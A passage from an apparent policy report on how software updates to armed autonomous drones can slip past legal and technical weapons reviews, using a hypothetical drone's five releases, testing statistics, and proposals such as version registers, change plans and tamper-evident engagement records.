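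These are good reasons not to send version 2 of the drone to an under secretary, but weaker reasons to have no other check on how the soldier's job has changed. A commander can take responsibility for a weapon only if they have an accurate idea of what it will do, and an update can make that idea wrong. The officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to "ready" in 2003 had the authority to prevent the shot but did not realise that the order would cause it.

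Human Rights Watch wants the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and to limit waivers. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists a legislative text that would require the Pentagon to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days, with the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. From these notices, Congress would learn of a weapon that skipped the senior review by waiver, but not of one that skipped it because an official had classified the weapon as semi-autonomous.

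In a letter to the Pentagon about the 2026 update, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked what safeguards protect civilians in countries that host American forces from both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. He also asked how the department would balance rapid adoption against the risk that an enemy could manipulate these weapons to harm civilians or friendly troops.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes a broader definition that would count the software connecting the steps of an attack, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. Officials would then have to classify a new targeting program on a server even if the drones it directs stayed the same. They would still have to decide whether the program or the person selects the target when a person approves what the program proposes.

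The Senate committee's draft could help answer that question because it would require weapons to record the data and logic behind target selection. Suppose a drone proposes targets and a soldier approves its first choice in all 500 attacks. A reviewer could find that pattern by comparing the records with the attacks, and could then ask how long the soldier had looked each time.

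## What reviews can detect, and proposals to detect more

The review regimes use different tests, so an update can be important under one and routine under another. Applying four regimes to the same hypothetical drone shows which changes all four miss.

### Five releases of one drone

Suppose an army buys a small armed drone that a soldier steers by hand into a vehicle. If the radio link fails, the drone breaks off and lands. Lawyers, testers and airworthiness officials approve this version, which becomes the reviewed baseline. Over the next two years the manufacturer issues five software releases, while the airframe, camera, computer and radio stay the same.

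| Release | Article 36 review, on a material-change test | US senior approval | Major change under aviation rules | New car-style identification number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The soldier marks a vehicle, and the drone follows it and dives | Probably | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2. If the link fails during a dive, the drone continues instead of breaking off | Arguably | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Software marks possible military vehicles, and the soldier approves one | Arguably | No | No | No |
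| 4. A retrained model raises fewer false alarms but proposes vehicles later, leaving the soldier 18 seconds to check instead of 30 | Probably not | No | No | No |
| 5. The soldier draws a box on the map, and the drone attacks any military vehicle it finds there | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably |

The last two columns are filled in as if the drone were an airliner or a car. The entries are based on two assumptions. The first is that the targeting software cannot affect the flight controls until Release 5, when the drone begins to fly its own search pattern. The second is that the army has numbered standards for flying and for lost-link behaviour, but none for recognising targets.

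Lawyers could dispute several of these answers. A project manager might call Release 2 immaterial because the drone performs the same dive as before, while a reviewer might reply that the soldier can no longer call it off. Release 4 is the clearest gap because it takes away 12 of the soldier's 30 seconds and probably meets none of the four tests. Under the car rules, the manufacturer would still have to log Releases 3 and 4, but no official would have to read the log.

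The characterisation that the GGE on LAWS drafted in December 2025 would cover Release 5 but none of the earlier releases. Those releases already let the drone find vehicles, follow them and finish a dive without a link, so to produce Release 5 the manufacturer may need to do little more than remove the soldier's tap. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) warned in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that turning a semi-autonomous weapon into a fully autonomous one could be as simple as throwing a software switch.

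American acquisition rules give little guidance on a change like Release 4. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) took two hypothetical programmes, one AI and one conventional, through the Pentagon's planning steps for software and rated the official guidance at each step as explicit, partial or absent. The core guidance was weak or absent on what should prompt retraining, how to trace a model's origins and what to do when its performance drifts. Supplementary documents filled some of the gaps, but programme offices had to work out for themselves how to apply them. The study covers documents, not real programmes, so a careful office may do better than the rules require.

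### The arithmetic of small steps

Suppose testers also measure how often the soldier and the drone together attack something that is not a military vehicle. The baseline rate is 2 per cent of attacks, and each release raises it by 1.5 percentage points. The army accepts each increase because the release also brings a benefit, such as more hits under jamming. The army requires a new review if the rate rises by 2 percentage points or more over the previous release.

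| Version | Wrong attacks | Rise over previous release | Rise over reviewed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.0% | | |
| Release 1 | 3.5% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Release 2 | 5.0% | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Release 3 | 6.5% | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Release 4 | 8.0% | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| Release 5 | 9.5% | 1.5 | 7.5 |

No single release reaches the 2-point threshold, so the rate of wrong attacks rises by 7.5 points without a review, from 4 in 200 to 19 in 200. If the army instead compared each release with the reviewed baseline, Release 2 would require a review.

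Comparing releases with a baseline does not by itself stop the rate of wrong attacks from rising. If reviewers approve Release 2 at 5 per cent, it becomes the baseline for the next review, at Release 4, when the rate is 8 per cent. Each time, the reviewers see a rise of 3 points and may find it tolerable. A fixed limit of 4 per cent would prevent this, because Release 2 would fail regardless of the baseline, but somebody would have to decide, and write down, what rate of wrong attacks is acceptable.

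### How many trials a review needs

These rules depend on testers knowing the error rates, which takes many trials to establish. Suppose a reviewer wants to be confident that fewer than 1 per cent of attacks go wrong. If the true rate were exactly 1 per cent, the chance of completing *n* trials without an error would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent at about 300 trials. So 300 error-free trials support the claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below 1 per cent. If one error occurs, the tester needs about 470 trials in total to make the same claim.

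Good drones can also fail the error-free test. A drone with a true error rate of 0.5 per cent, well inside the limit, has only about a 22 per cent chance of completing 300 trials without an error.

Comparing two versions takes longer. To tell an error rate of 2 per cent from one of 4 per cent, testers need this many trials of each version:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 1,140

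Using 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, counting differences in either direction, and using 0.84 gives testers an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real doubling. With only 300 trials of each version, their chance of detecting it would be about 30 per cent.

The same formula gives the number of trials for the rates in the example.

| Comparison | Error rates | Trials of each version |
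|---|---|---|
| Baseline and Release 1 | 2.0% and 3.5% | About 1,860 |
| Release 4 and Release 5 | 8.0% and 9.5% | About 5,570 |
| Baseline and Release 2 | 2.0% and 5.0% | About 590 |
| Baseline and Release 5 | 2.0% and 9.5% | About 150 |

Comparing each release with the baseline is therefore stricter and also takes fewer trials. An army that tests each release only against the previous one would need thousands of trials, because the differences between consecutive releases are the smallest.

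Testers can run a recognition model on stored video with little effort, but measuring the soldier's decisions as well takes a person's time in every trial. At ten minutes a trial, 1,140 trials take 190 hours for each version. The trials also have to differ from one another, because 1,140 pictures of one truck on a sunny range provide little evidence of how well the model recognizes trucks in general. The ICRC has urged states to keep a requirement for testing in "realistic and variable operational environments" in any UN text on autonomous weapons.

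Testers can detect some changes without statistics. Cutting the link in the middle of a dive can expose the change in Release 2 in a single flight. A tester with a stopwatch can detect the change in Release 4 in an afternoon, but one who measures only error rates might never find it, because the new model makes fewer mistakes on stored video. A reviewer who knows what has changed can often choose a short test, which is a good reason to demand detailed release notes.

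### What outsiders can learn

Journalists, treaty inspectors and foreign governments can't run such trials. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024), a physicist's article for Lawfare, explains the difficulty. Inspectors could check a ban on all armed drones by looking for bomb bays, guns and missile attachment points. But around 40 countries already own armed drones and will not give them up. A remotely controlled drone can also be physically identical to an autonomous one, just as all five releases of the invented drone would look the same to an inspector.

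Inspectors could ask to read the software, but armed forces would regard this as far too intrusive. Even if they allowed it, they could load a different version as soon as the inspectors left. Altmann concludes that nobody can confirm in advance that a drone cannot attack autonomously. A US government commission on AI called arms control for such weapons "currently technically unverifiable".

That leaves the evidence from attacks that have already happened, and from what manufacturers say.

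| Evidence | What it can show about the drone | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Parts in wreckage | Whether it could receive commands, and how powerful its computer was | Which release it was running |
| Readable software in wreckage | Its functions, target types and perhaps its settings | Which functions it used in this attack, unless a flight log survives |
| Video of a strike | That something kept a vehicle in view during the dive | Whether a person or software chose the vehicle |
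| Sales claims | Functions that attract customers, such as those in Releases 3 and 5 | Changes that nobody advertises, such as Releases 2 and 4, and what crews actually use |

Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, argues that investigators should concentrate on wreckage, because Russia and Ukraine have each built more than a million drones and lose enormous numbers of them. He considers a drone's inability to receive commands strong evidence that it operated autonomously. An AI chip is not conclusive, since it may only help with the final dive, but he regards the absence of one as strong evidence that a drone lacks autonomous capabilities. That last inference is risky because the Harpy, which was searching for radars by itself before such chips existed, needs only a stored library of signals.

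Behaviour can also provide clues. If drones respond faster than a person could, or hundreds of them adapt to events at once, individual operators are probably not controlling them. But drones on programmed routes can also look coordinated, so Kallenborn looks for changes of behaviour in response to something unexpected. Neither clue would help much with the invented drone, which attacks one vehicle at a time at an ordinary speed.

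Code recovered from wreckage cannot by itself establish which object a drone picked. According to the Norwegian news agency NTB, Ukrainian investigators examined wreckage from the Molniya drone attack that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia and from several other attacks. They had the unencrypted recognition code, but Asia Times still describes the Molniya's target as "probably propane tanks". Other wreckage may reveal less. Kallenborn warns that military drones can have strong encryption or destroy their own electronics.

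Weak verification is common in arms control. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), at Uppsala University, analysed 128 treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40 per cent of the weapons they regulate have no oversight. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, even though these have no compliance measures. But a soldier can recognise an expanding bullet, and a state that breaks the ban has to manufacture and distribute something new. A state could break a ban through drone software without its own soldiers noticing.

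Gubrud and Altmann also expected that effective autonomous weapons would need extensive testing, which would be hard to hide. This expectation is less reassuring for a weapon developed through updates. The Bumblebee's makers improved it with data from combat flights under human control, which means that much of its apparently ordinary use was also testing.

### Comparing each release with the reviewed baseline

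This proposal addresses the accumulation of small changes more directly than the others. American medical guidance and the UN rules on vehicle software already require such comparisons, so an army could copy a rule already in use. It would have to keep the baseline software, a few drones able to run it and the original test material. It would also need a contract that stops the manufacturer from preventing it from reinstalling old versions.

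Baseline test results go out of date. If the enemy begins to disguise its vehicles, the old model will do worse on the current battlefield than it did in the original tests. An army that compares a new model's results from today with an old model's results from two years ago may reject a real improvement. Testers can avoid this by running both models on the same recent material, which adds to the cost.

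A comparison can also cover only what somebody recorded. If nobody timed the soldier at Release 3, reviewers have no earlier figure to compare with Release 4. The baseline file should therefore list who performs each task, how long they have and what information they see, as well as the error rates. Collecting this takes a few days of observation and would make it easy to find the change in the example that is otherwise hardest to detect.

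A fixed limit on targets could support the comparison, because it would stay the same however often the baseline changed. The ICRC wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. This would exclude, for example, a civilian bus that carries troops for a time and returns to civilian use before the strike. If an update added buses to the target library of Release 5, it would immediately break the limit, and reviewers could show this without running a thousand trials. Earlier UN drafts contained this restriction, but negotiators removed it. The restriction would also apply only to autonomous weapons, so it would not cover the first four releases.

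### Tying the review to a registered version

Comparing versions is useful only if an army knows which version each drone is running. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a legal register for AI systems, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), in *Law at the Speed of AI*. Most of the proposal concerns companies whose AI agents make contracts and payments, but its section on defence deals with the risk that a system in the field differs from the one lawyers reviewed.

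The armed force would register each autonomous system and the exact state of its model, and tie the weapons review to that entry. Checks at set points would then show whether the system still matched the entry. Software checks of this kind typically use a hash, a short code calculated from a file, which changes if anyone alters a single character. If the system no longer matched, it would lose some or all of its permission to operate. An onboard chip could enforce this without a communications link, using limits the force had loaded before launch. Blycha and colleagues illustrate the chip with a fictional search-and-rescue drone that loses contact in the mountains.

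A register of this kind would reveal all five releases of the invented drone, including Release 4, though it would reveal Release 2 only if the hash covered the settings file. It would also have shown which aircraft had which software, which Airbus reportedly could not determine in real time in November 2025.

A hash shows only that something has changed. It changes whether an update corrects a spelling mistake in a menu or hands target selection to the software. If reviewers receive 48 trivial alerts out of 50, they may start approving alerts without reading them, much as operators do with an accurate machine. The register therefore needs a second step, in which someone sorts the changes by their effect on the operator.

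Settings that soldiers choose from a menu also complicate the hash check. If the hash includes them, a drone fails the check whenever a unit changes a setting for a mission, but leaving them out lets a unit lower a recognition threshold unnoticed. An army could instead register a permitted range, such as any threshold between 80 and 95 per cent, and have the software reject values outside it.

Nobody has yet shown that AULA would work in a weapon. Blycha and colleagues are still running simulations of the general system and have not reported results. They acknowledge that they need a full account of how an attacker might defeat it, including by forging or suppressing records, and they leave its application to lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. An army would have to pay for the register, the chips and the people who run them, and commanders would worry that a false mismatch could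 make the chip ground their drones mid-battle. A register that alerts reviewers but cannot stop a drone would avoid that risk and still provide most of the information.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

A pre-authorised change plan, which American law allows for medical devices, could spare reviewers many of those alerts. It addresses the problem of speed, since an army cannot hold a full review every few weeks. Suppose the invented drone has reached Release 3 and the army expects to retrain the model often. Its plan might contain the following:

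1. **Permitted changes.** The manufacturer may retrain the model to recognise the vehicle types already in the library, including disguised ones. It may not add types, alter the lost-link behaviour or change how the soldier approves a target.
2. **Tests.** Army testers run each model on 2,000 recent video clips, half of them showing civilian vehicles. The rate of wrong proposals must stay below 4 per cent and within 2 points of the baseline. In trials with soldiers, the time for checking a proposal must not fall below 25 seconds.
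3. **Failure.** A model that fails any test goes to a full review.

Release 4 would fail because it leaves the soldier only 18 seconds, even though it raises fewer false alarms. Release 5 would fall outside the plan. A model that recognises camouflage netting better and passes the tests could be on the drones within days. The arrangement seems compatible with Article 36 if the lawyers' first review considers every version the plan allows, because the legal check would still come before use.

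Most of the work comes early, when officials decide what to measure, but they also have to keep collecting new clips. The army should keep the clips secret, because a manufacturer that has them can train its model to pass the test.

Medical device makers can usually predict their updates, but many changes to a weapon are responses to an enemy. A plan that covers netting may not cover decoys or smoke. Officials will be tempted to write plans so broad that they permit almost anything, and they may not enforce the limits during a war. The FDA can seize a device whose maker departs from its plan, but an army is unlikely to confiscate drones it urgently needs.

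An expiry date on the change plan would help. If the plan lapsed every year, reviewers would have to look at the drone even when no single update had seemed important. In 2016 the British campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty provision, described research with Harvard Law School into how regulators handle medicines, pesticides, nuclear power and the less-lethal weapons that police use. The early findings supported automatic continuing review, a fresh review when new evidence of harm appears, and independent bodies to enforce the rules.

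### Review by lawyers in the theatre

Some updates are needed before a headquarters can review them. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes a scenario, discussed by lawyers and engineers at a symposium in May 2025, in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and the sensors of autonomous weapons no longer recognise the tanks. Engineers can update the software within hours, but under US Army rules a substantial change to the weapon's intended use or expected effects invalidates the original legal opinion. A single office in the Army's legal branch then has to write a new one.

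In their article, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough call this office a "single point of failure". McKee is the senior lawyer of US Army Europe-Africa, and Colclough teaches at West Point. They suggest three reforms. Lawyers in the units could write preliminary reviews, with final approval higher up. Headquarters could review a base system once and let lawyers in the region where the forces are fighting review changes to it. The central office could also set up a faster board, with software that sorts the requests. McKee and Colclough also want the Army to define more strictly which changes are substantial, and in particular to specify when retraining a model on new enemy tactics requires a review.

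The tyres are a good test of that definition. Suppose the retrained model again recognises 85 of 100 disguised tanks, up from 30 before the update. The engineers would report this as a success. But farmers use old tyres to hold down the covers on heaps of animal feed, and lorries carry tyres to garages. If the new model also mistakes 9 of 100 such objects for tanks, up from 2, the update has increased the danger to civilians, which the recognition rate doesn't show. A lawyer in Washington might not think to ask how often the model makes this mistake, but one in the theatre might, knowing what local farms look like.

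The local lawyer also works for the commander who wants the update, perhaps in time for an attack the next morning. Few units have engineers who could run the necessary tests. Nobody can fly 1,140 trials overnight, although engineers could run the model on stored video of farms and garages. Lawyers in different theatres may reach different conclusions, so that the same drone has several legally approved versions. An army would need to train the lawyers, give them access to testers and send every decision back to the central office.

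Delegation would also make small steps harder to detect if each lawyer compared an update only with the last one a colleague had approved. McKee and Colclough's second reform partly avoids this, because headquarters would have reviewed a base system that could serve as the common baseline. The central office should set limits on the changes that theatre lawyers may approve. A theatre lawyer could then approve the tyre update after seeing both figures, but could not approve Release 5.

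### Engagement records that are hard to alter

All of these proposals examine software. Gubrud and Altmann suggest recording what people did instead, because a record can show who ordered an attack even if nobody may inspect the weapon's code. Their system, which Altmann updated in 2024, would work roughly like this:

1. During an attack, the control station records the video that the operator saw, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander.
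2. The station calculates a hash of this record. A device with a publicly known design, which they call a "glass box", stores the hash and the time. The armed force keeps the record itself.
3. The station sends the hash and time to a second glass box on the weapon, which also notes when the weapon fires.
4. Inspectors from an international organisation regularly collect the hashes, which reveal nothing about the attack.
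5. Months later, the inspectors choose some attacks, at random or because they are suspicious, and ask for the original records. If the hash of a record still matches, nobody has altered it. The times show whether a human command came before the shot.

For the first four releases of the invented drone, the system's records would include a soldier's command to steer the drone, mark a target or approve an attack. The record of an autonomous attack by Release 5 would include no such command. An investigator could therefore tell whether a weapon able to attack autonomously had actually done so, which the UN panel on Libya could not do for the Kargu.

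Altmann considers the extra cost negligible compared with the cost of developing and maintaining the weapons, since armed forces already routinely record remote attacks. That is plausible for a large drone that returns to base, but less certain for guidance modules that cost about $1,500 each and that an army uses by the tens of thousands. Even with these modules, however, most of the equipment is in the control station, which survives the attack.

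The scheme also fits such drones badly because a drone that explodes destroys its own glass box. Altmann suggests that the drone could send its data to the control station just before the attack, but he acknowledges that somebody still has to work out the rules for these weapons. After Release 2, the drone may have no link at that moment. The record would then show which vehicle the soldier marked but not which one the drone hit. A treaty would need a rule for incomplete records, because otherwise a state could blame jamming for every gap. Altmann also lists cheating as an unsolved problem. A state could have a soldier press a button for each attack while the software made the real choice.

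Gubrud and Altmann tried to exclude such empty approvals by requiring commanders to judge each target without relying on machine recognition. The drone would be unacceptable under that standard as early as Release 3, when its software begins to propose vehicles. Armies that have bought such software are unlikely to accept the standard, and in November 2026 the states in Geneva could not even agree to negotiate a ban.

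An army could still use the recordings for its own reviews, without a treaty or inspectors. Suppose soldiers took a median of 20 seconds to approve a target under Release 3 but only 11 seconds under Release 4. Recordings from the control stations would show the change within days of the update, and a reviewer could find it without reading any code. The army would only need to assign someone outside the drone unit to check.
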